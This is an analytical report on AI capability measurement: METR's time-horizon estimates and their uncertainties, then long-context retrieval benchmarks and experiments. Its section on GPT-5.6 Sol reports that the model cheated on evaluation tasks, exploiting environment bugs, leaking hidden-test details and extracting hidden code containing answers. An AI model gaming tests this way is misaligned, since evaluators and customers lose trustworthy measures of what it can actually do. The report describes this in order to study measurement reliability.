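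A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised will often need it to succeed more than 80% of the time. Extending the first-reported curve to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds, which is hard to take seriously as a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. Even if METR is right, the current horizon matters more than its growth rate to someone deciding what to delegate today.

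### From minutes to half a day

The March 2025 paper found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows a little more than threefold in a year.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

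The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old figures for models before 2023. Growth over shorter periods was faster with the new suite. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109. Most of the difference came from revised horizons at the two ends of the chart. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the estimated pace depends partly on which tasks the suite includes.

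The table gives 50% horizons on the new suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
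| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are the January estimates. The last row includes a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, after finding that its fitting procedure had wrongly penalised steep slopes. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and lowered Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to just under 12.

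The upper end of the interval in the last row is more than twelve times the lower end. METR's Ajeya Cotra warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, that the lengths of many of those were guesses, and that the models had nearly saturated it. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is hard to estimate when so few tasks are longer than that.

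METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls for much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two successful human attempts at every task would take specialists 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks.

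On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not establish one (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success to pursue.

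### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

Besides the shortage of long tasks described in the notice, the suite is vulnerable to cheating. In June 2026, METR began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than it had seen in any public model on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, to get a better result without solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

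METR's normal rule is to mark such attempts as failures. METR (2026) also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the normal rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the last is nearly seven working weeks. The upper limit in the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks, so almost nothing limits the top of the curve.

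Counting cheating as a failure can make the horizon too short, because an agent that copies a hidden answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Customers have more reason to use the lower figure, which counts cheating as a failure, because real jobs seldom come with a hidden answer to copy, and an agent that passes the check without doing the work costs them money. But even the lower figure depends on reviewers catching the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often agents cheat.

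METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of their review.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

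METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

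The two figures fit the earlier record. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the 12 hours Opus 4.6 reached in February, it would be about 46 hours by September, compared with 24 if it doubled every seven months. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. These figures put the outcome near the top of that range, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

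A working week is still only a rough estimate of a task's length. METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times and calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. So a task estimated at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but not if researchers consistently guess too high or too low.

For the update, METR also tested judgement, which matters for automating AI research and is hard for a program to grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that grades rose within a year from "clearly below the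 bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. These statements can both be true if a design can pass without being one that METR would use. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work needing judgement, which is harder to reconcile with a grade above the bar, even a borderline one. The Newsroom America summary is the more detailed account.

In a second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably the collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) lists among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. An agent evaluating an argument has no hidden test to pass and little to gain from a hundred quick attempts. Developers have the same difficulty in training, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether the model succeeded.

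METR (2026) made a similar distinction in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a constrained version of a speed contest for AI researchers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the time-horizon chart will probably continue to describe verifiable tasks best.

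### A few tasks, and uncertain human times

When Opus 4.5 was the leading model, *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then determined the result. One or two lucky successes would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon, and a developer could try to get such successes by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like METR's.

METR's larger suite of January 2026 partly answered this. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval had been 4.4 times its horizon, and the new tasks reduced that to 2.3 times. METR also checked whether models did better on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models, removing those tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic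 told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at optimisation problems of this kind in general. Its scores may well reflect real ability, but it is concerning that a few tasks could account for two fifths of the leading model's horizon.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate how this affects the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, about a third less than the official figure. METR warns against relying on that number because the method is compatible with anything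 from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Correcting a different fault has the opposite effect. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for these failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

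The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate from one model to the next would be the same. Errors in the human times affect the growth rate only if their relative size changes with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then be too short for a typical expert, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the missing data.

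### Uneven steps on the scale

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

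The spline is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. A model that can do the two-minute task will soon do the half-hour one. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the straight line METR assumed. Fithian's revised horizons also predict results he left out of the fitting better than the original horizons do.

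GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, an increase of about four doublings. Roughly three of those doublings lie in the flat region, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The rise from one hour to a working week happened outside that region, where lengthening the horizon takes a larger gain in ability. The objection therefore weakens the evidence of rapid progress in 2023 and 2024 much more than the evidence for 2025 and 2026.

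METR had already acknowledged in its March analysis that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models. It listed assigning each task a separate difficulty as an improvement it had not yet tried, but thought such changes were unlikely to move the results outside their already wide intervals. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well the assumptions hold, and METR's November update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

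### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Improving the curve would not help if the tasks were unlike the work people want done. METR's tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and knowledge of what the team has already tried.

METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by rating their longer tasks on 16 properties that might make real work harder for an agent. They found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In *The length of horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant welcomed these experiments but thought they did not address the main concern, whether the tasks represented real work. That seems right, because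 rating tasks in the suite can't reveal much about kinds of work the suite leaves out.

METR also found similar exponential growth in fields outside the suite, but from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Agents' success rates were substantially lower when people judged their code as a whole, including whether a project could use it, than when automatic tests scored it.

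Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. Even so, a factor of 33 is far larger than any of the statistical corrections to Opus 4.6's horizon.

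## Benchmark scores on finding information in long inputs

An agent on a week-long job collects instructions, files, error messages and records of its earlier attempts. These can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the agent has to find the right line when it needs it. Context windows have been big enough to hold this much text since 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million tokens, about 5,000 pages by Google Cloud's count. A model may still fail to find information in text that fits in its window, and since 2023 researchers have tested this with increasingly difficult searches.

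### One planted fact

Greg Kamradt published the simplest test, needle in a haystack, in 2023. He inserted a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day into a collection of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, then asked the model what to do in San Francisco. The tester repeats this with texts of different lengths and with the sentence at different depths, then averages the results.

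The developers of a family of Brazilian models stopped using the needle test because most current models score above 98% on it, according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on whole novels, explained that the needle test is easy because the needle is unrelated to the text around it, so it stands out, and the answer depends only on that one short passage. In a contract or a shop's rulebook, the relevant sentence looks much like the sentences around it.

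### Many facts, and chains of facts

*RULER* (2024) added more needles and tasks that a simple search can't solve. One of them is variable tracking. Lines like these lie far apart in the filler text:

```
X1 = 12345
X2 = X1
X7 = 90210
X3 = X2
```

The model has to list every variable that holds the value 12345. Searching for the number finds only X1, so the model has to follow the chain to reach X2 and X3. In other tasks, the model has to list the most common words in the input, which makes every part of it relevant, or answer a question using a passage placed among many others.

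RULER tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models scored perfectly on the ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test, but almost all got worse at the other tasks as the input grew. Some copied chunks of the input instead of answering, and some ignored the input and answered from what they had learned in training.

*RULERv2* arranges its tasks by difficulty, from basic retrieval to solving problems using several documents, so testers can see the level at which a model starts to fail. All 31 models in the study did worse on longer inputs, including those with million-token windows. In NVIDIA's documentation for the benchmark, one open-weight model's score drops from 87.3 at the shortest of eight input lengths to 36.1 at the longest. Models did better when they retrieved the relevant text before solving the problem, and those that reasoned in writing before answering used this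 strategy without being told to.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

In most of these tests the question and the needle share words, so a model can match those words without understanding either sentence. Modarressi and colleagues removed that overlap in NoLiMa (2025), short for "no literal matching". *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The word "Dresden" isn't in the text, so the model has to know where the opera house is.

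GPT-4o scored 99.3% on very short NoLiMa inputs and 69.7% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. Small models do far worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small models on NoLiMa and on an ordinary question-answering task.

| Model | Task | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Question answering | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
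| Qwen3-4B | Question answering | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

Both models seem to cope well with 32,000 tokens on the ordinary task but mostly fail at 4,000 on NoLiMa. Neither is a frontier model, so the figures are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but they show how much the wording of a question can matter. Real customers seldom use the rulebook's vocabulary. For example, someone who needs the rule on defective goods might write that a bottle "drips in my bag".

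A model can also give the right answer without having found the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore requires the model to cite the sentence it relied on, in haystacks of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). Some versions add a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. If that needle placed the opera house in Hamburg, a model that still answered "Dresden" would be relying on its memory instead of the text.

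### Whole documents

HELMET (2024) replaced most of the filler text with realistic tasks. Its seven kinds of task include summarising, answering questions about long documents, writing with citations and ranking passages by relevance. In a ranking task, a model might get the question "Can I take a lithium battery on a plane?" and a long list of passages, and have to put the most useful ones first. Inputs go up to 128,000 tokens. Another model grades the summaries and long-document answers, because counting the words they shared with a reference answer had measured quality poorly. HELMET found that scores on synthetic needle tests did not reliably predict scores on the realistic tasks.

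AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions, each about a set of documents totaling around 100,000 tokens. A typical question might be which of several companies had the steepest fall in operating income, and what that company planned to invest the next year. No single passage contains the answer, so the model has to find a figure in each report, compare them, and go back to one report for the plan. A judge model checks the short answer against a reference answer.

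*LooGLE v2* uses real texts from law, finance, games and code, the longest of which is two million tokens. The best of the ten models in the original study scored 59.2%.

These tests are closer to what customers do with long documents, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed a passage or misread it. Developers instead mostly report scores on two synthetic tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, which are easier to grade and to extend to a million tokens.

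### MRCR v2: the sixth of eight poems

Google researchers introduced MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) in 2024, and OpenAI released a harder public version in 2025. Version 2 of OpenAI's benchmark corrects the reference answers for about 5% of the tasks.

The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a blog post about rocks or a poem about tapirs. In the eight-needle version, the user makes one of these requests eight times and gets a different text each time. The conversation ends with an instruction to reproduce one of the eight texts, such as the sixth poem about tapirs, with a given random string in front of it.

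Searching for "tapirs" finds all eight poems, and the model can tell them apart only by their order. It has to find every one, count to the sixth and copy it. An agent has a similar task when its record contains eight drafts of the same file and the user wants the one from before last Tuesday's changes.

An answer without the random string scores zero. For the others, a standard Python function measures how similar the answer is to the correct text:

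similarity = 2M / T

The similarity between the correct poem and the model's answer is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in matching stretches and T is the total number of characters in both texts. If each text has 1,000 characters and 400 of them match, the similarity is 800/2,000, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average similarity over all tasks. A model can score 76% without copying 76 out of 100 poems perfectly, because a partly correct copy earns partial credit and even the wrong poem may earn a little.

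OpenAI groups the tasks into length bands, each twice as long as the one before. The lowest runs from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and the highest, which developers write as "512K–1M", runs from 524,288 to 1,048,576. Each band has 100 eight-needle tasks.

Google DeepMind uses its own version, GDM-MRCR v2. It reports an average score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and a "pointwise" score for inputs of one million tokens only. Google (2025) explained that it kept the average to stay comparable with earlier results and added the pointwise score to show what the model could do at full length.

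### GraphWalks: following links

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the context window with a list of one-way links between points that have meaningless names. A tiny version looks like this:

```
a3 -> f7
a3 -> c2
e1 -> c2
f7 -> d9
c2 -> d9
c2 -> b4
```

In a parents task, the model must list the points that link directly to a given one. The parents of c2, for example, are a3 and e1. In a breadth-first task, the model is given a starting point and a number of steps, and must list the points that many steps away. Starting from a3, the answer is f7 and c2 for one step, and d9 and b4 for two steps.

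The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are four correct points and the model lists five, three of which are right, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 is about 67%.

For a parents task, the model can read through the list once and note every line that ends in c2. A breadth-first task requires a new search from every point reached, and if the model misses a link at the first step, it also misses everything beyond that link. At one million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents tasks and 79.4 on breadth-first tasks, while Opus 4.8 scored 83.3 and 68.1, according to Agentpedia. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first tasks, about 12 points higher than at one million.

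According to NVIDIA's documentation, its version of GraphWalks changes OpenAI's original scoring logic, so two GraphWalks scores may not measure quite the same thing.

### Scores near one million tokens

Eight-needle MRCR v2 has the longest public record at this length. In the table below, the scores for OpenAI's and Meta's latest models come from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, copied the Gemini 3 Pro score from Google's results. The spring 2026 scores, which come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, are second-hand and less certain. The models are in rough order of release.

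| Model | Score | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% | 1M (Google's version) | Kellogg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 512K–1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 1M | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 512K–1M | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | 1M (Google's version) | Google DeepMind |
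| Muse Spark 1.2 | 55.5% | 512K–1M | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% | 512K–1M | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 512K–1M | OpenAI |

In March 2026, three models advertised with a million-token context window scored roughly 25%, 37% and 76%. By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra were close to the maximum. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and Astra followed a day later. Astra also scored 100% in the next band down, from 256K to 512K tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

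He may be right for this kind of search. But the tasks follow a fixed recipe, so a developer could generate any number of practice conversations. Muse Spark gained 43 points between two minor versions. Either training on similar exercises or a broad improvement in handling long inputs could produce a jump like that, and MRCR scores alone don't show which did.

The test has little room left to measure progress, and developers already differ in what they report. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 lists only one test under "Long context", a programming benchmark called ProgramBench. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives an MRCR score of 97.0% for inputs up to 128,000 tokens but has no row for one million, although the model accepts inputs that long and its predecessor's card included that row. A buyer can't compare the latest models from all four companies on any one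 of these tests at full length.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two companies that both report "MRCR at 1M" may have used different input lengths. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 90% at 512,000 tokens to 50% at one million, its average over OpenAI's top band would be about 70%, while its pointwise score at one million would be 50%. Google's models may therefore look somewhat worse in the table than they would on OpenAI's version, apart from any difference in the tasks.

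The measured length of a text also depends on the model, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. OpenAI's bands use OpenAI's tokens. If another company's model needs 20% more tokens for the same text, a conversation of 900,000 tokens becomes 1,080,000 and no longer fits in a million-token window. The tester then has to leave the task out, cut the text or count it as a failure. GPT-6 Astra's advertised window of 1,050,000 tokens is just large enough for the longest tasks in the top band. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* avoids the problem by measuring its haystacks in characters.

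Reasoning effort probably affects these scores a great deal, because a model that writes out a list of the tapir poems before answering is less likely to miscount. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 at its "max" setting but lists version 1.2 at "xhigh", so some of the 43-point gain may come from the different setting.

The samples are also small. With 100 tasks in a band, the 95% interval around a score of 74% is up to 8.6 points either way. That figure assumes each task is scored pass or fail, and partial credit can only narrow the interval. The differences among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore too small to rank them, as is the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3. The jump from about 74% to more than 96% is too large to be chance.

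Some differences come from careless copying. Most pages give Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at one million tokens, while Aigazine gives 78.3%. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists 93.0% without stating a length, and that figure is probably for shorter inputs. Comparing it with GPT-5.4's 36.6% would make the gap between the two models look much wider than it is.

### When a newer model scores lower

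Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, about 44 points below Opus 4.6, the model it replaced. CodingFleet describes the drop as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. Honesty can lower the score, because a model that admits it can't identify the sixth poem scores zero. But a blind guess among eight poems is right only one time in eight, so refusing to make blind guesses would lower the score by at most 12.5 points, plus any partial credit the wrong poems earn. Honesty could explain the whole drop only if the model also declined to answer when it had a fairly good idea of the answer.

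There are more ordinary explanations. A new version may split text into more tokens, spend less effort on a task that looks like simple copying, or have been trained in a way that favoured other skills. No model gets better at everything with each release, and developers have to decide which losses to accept. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, OpenAI's context window shrank from a million tokens in GPT-4.1 to 256,000 in GPT-5.2, then returned to a million in GPT-5.4 as a premium option.

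A company whose product depends on very long inputs should therefore repeat its own tests before switching to a newer model. For example, Opus 4.7 could be better than Opus 4.6 at most tasks but a worse choice for searching a million tokens of case files.

### Advertised and usable windows

A model's usable window is the longest input on which it is still accurate enough. Unlike the advertised window, it depends on the task and on how much accuracy the user needs. RULER defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it scores above 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

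With a similar threshold of 85% on MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol has a usable window of about 512,000 tokens. It scores 91.5% between 256K and 512K tokens and 73.8% in the next band. Muse Spark 1.2 scores 66.3% between 256K and 512K, so its usable window is shorter. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 pass at every reported length, even with a threshold of 95%. At that threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol fails in both bands above.

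Theeight-needle and single-needle tests give very different estimates of how much of its advertised window a model can reliably use, so the rule of thumb CodingFleet cites, 50% to 65%, can't be right for every model and task. CodingFleet's own figures include 99% for Gemini 3 on a single needle at one million tokens, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% at that length with eight needles. Its usable window is the full million tokens when measured with one needle and far shorter when measured with eight.

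Harder questions can reduce accuracy more than longer inputs do. The reseller Opper lists GPT-6 Astra at 81% on "long-context reasoning", which is probably AA-LCR. If so, the model scores lower when answering questions about real documents totaling 100,000 tokens than when finding the right poem in an input up to ten times as long.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash allows a similar comparison for four mid-priced models, listing their scores on both MRCR and GDP.pdf, the set of professional questions about PDF documents.

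| Model | MRCR, up to 128K | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | 28.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is last on MRCR by ten points and second on GDP.pdf, although the gaps between the lower three models on GDP.pdf are small enough to be chance. GDP.pdf is graded strictly, and some questions need expert knowledge as well as careful reading, so a model can fail a question even after finding the right information. But all four models fail about two thirds of the questions or more, and a law firm or a bank could learn little from even a perfect MRCR score about how often a model will answer such questions correctly.

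## Experiments on why long inputs lower accuracy

Scores on MRCR and GDP.pdf show that models fail on long inputs but not why. Possible causes include the position of the relevant passage, other text that resembles it, the length of the input itself, and the number of steps the question requires. Since 2023, researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

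### Where the passage is

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They then changed only that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% from memory with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst positions, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

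A version of the same model with a larger context window gave almost identical results, which rules out a shortage of space as the cause. The inputs were short by current standards, at most about 6,000 tokens. When *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

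Long inputs no longer lower the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple questions. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, spread 20 invented exchanges evenly through scripts of the television series *Friends*, such as one in which Monica tells Phoebe that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. The model correctly answered all 26 questions about these exchanges at each of seven lengths, the longest filling 92% of its million-token window. McKinnon notes that the questions were not paraphrased and that no other facts competed with the planted ones.

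The same model is less reliable on other lookups. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tests searches of long transcripts, it scored above 95% on exact matches up to 400,000 tokens but 84% at 900,000. On approximate matches, it scored about 85% at middle lengths and 69% at 900,000.

### What surrounds it

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) found a much larger position effect, but only with certain kinds of surrounding text. The researchers put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. They filled the rest with other maths problems and their worked solutions, those problems without solutions, or encyclopedia and news text. They tested nine models from Chinese developers on 50 problems per condition, with inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

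The table shows accuracy at 64,000 tokens with worked solutions as filler, for an older and a newer model from each of four developers.

| Developer | Older model | End | Middle | Newer model | End | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
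| Moonshot | Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

With encyclopedia and news text as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash scored two points higher when the target problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. Length and position alone therefore cannot explain its 8% accuracy with maths problems as filler, since both were the same in that test. At 64,000 tokens, 98% of its wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so the model was probably solving or copying a neighbouring problem. When Zhang and colleagues left the target problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end, the model's accuracy returned to 96%.

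Newer models do better than older ones when the filler is worked solutions, but not when it is unsolved problems. With unsolved problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points when the target question was in the middle of the input, depending on the model and input length. The model first has to identify which problem to answer, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the drop may be due more to interference from similar questions than to position. Each score has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

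*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier Gemini Flash model. The model scored 18% when the task came at the top, followed by 16,000 tokens of questions and answers on other subjects. It scored 46%, close to its result with no extra text, when those tokens were replaced with unrelated text. Repeating the task kept its score near 44% even at 64,000 tokens.

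The strongest models of late 2026 seem much less sensitive to surrounding text, at least when there is little of it. *VELD-QA* (2026) gave models either exactly the pages needed to answer a question or the top three pages from a search. When the search results included every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

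### Length with nothing to distract

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length lowers accuracy when the model can find everything it needs. They split ordinary short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three.

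The first test checked retrieval by asking the model to recite the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in two stages. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, and Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell by 48 points at 30,000 spaces. They then masked the filler. A model processes each token by drawing on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and masking stops it from drawing on the filler. The model therefore works from the same text as in the short version, but the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence.

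| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama, 30,000 masked | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral, 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

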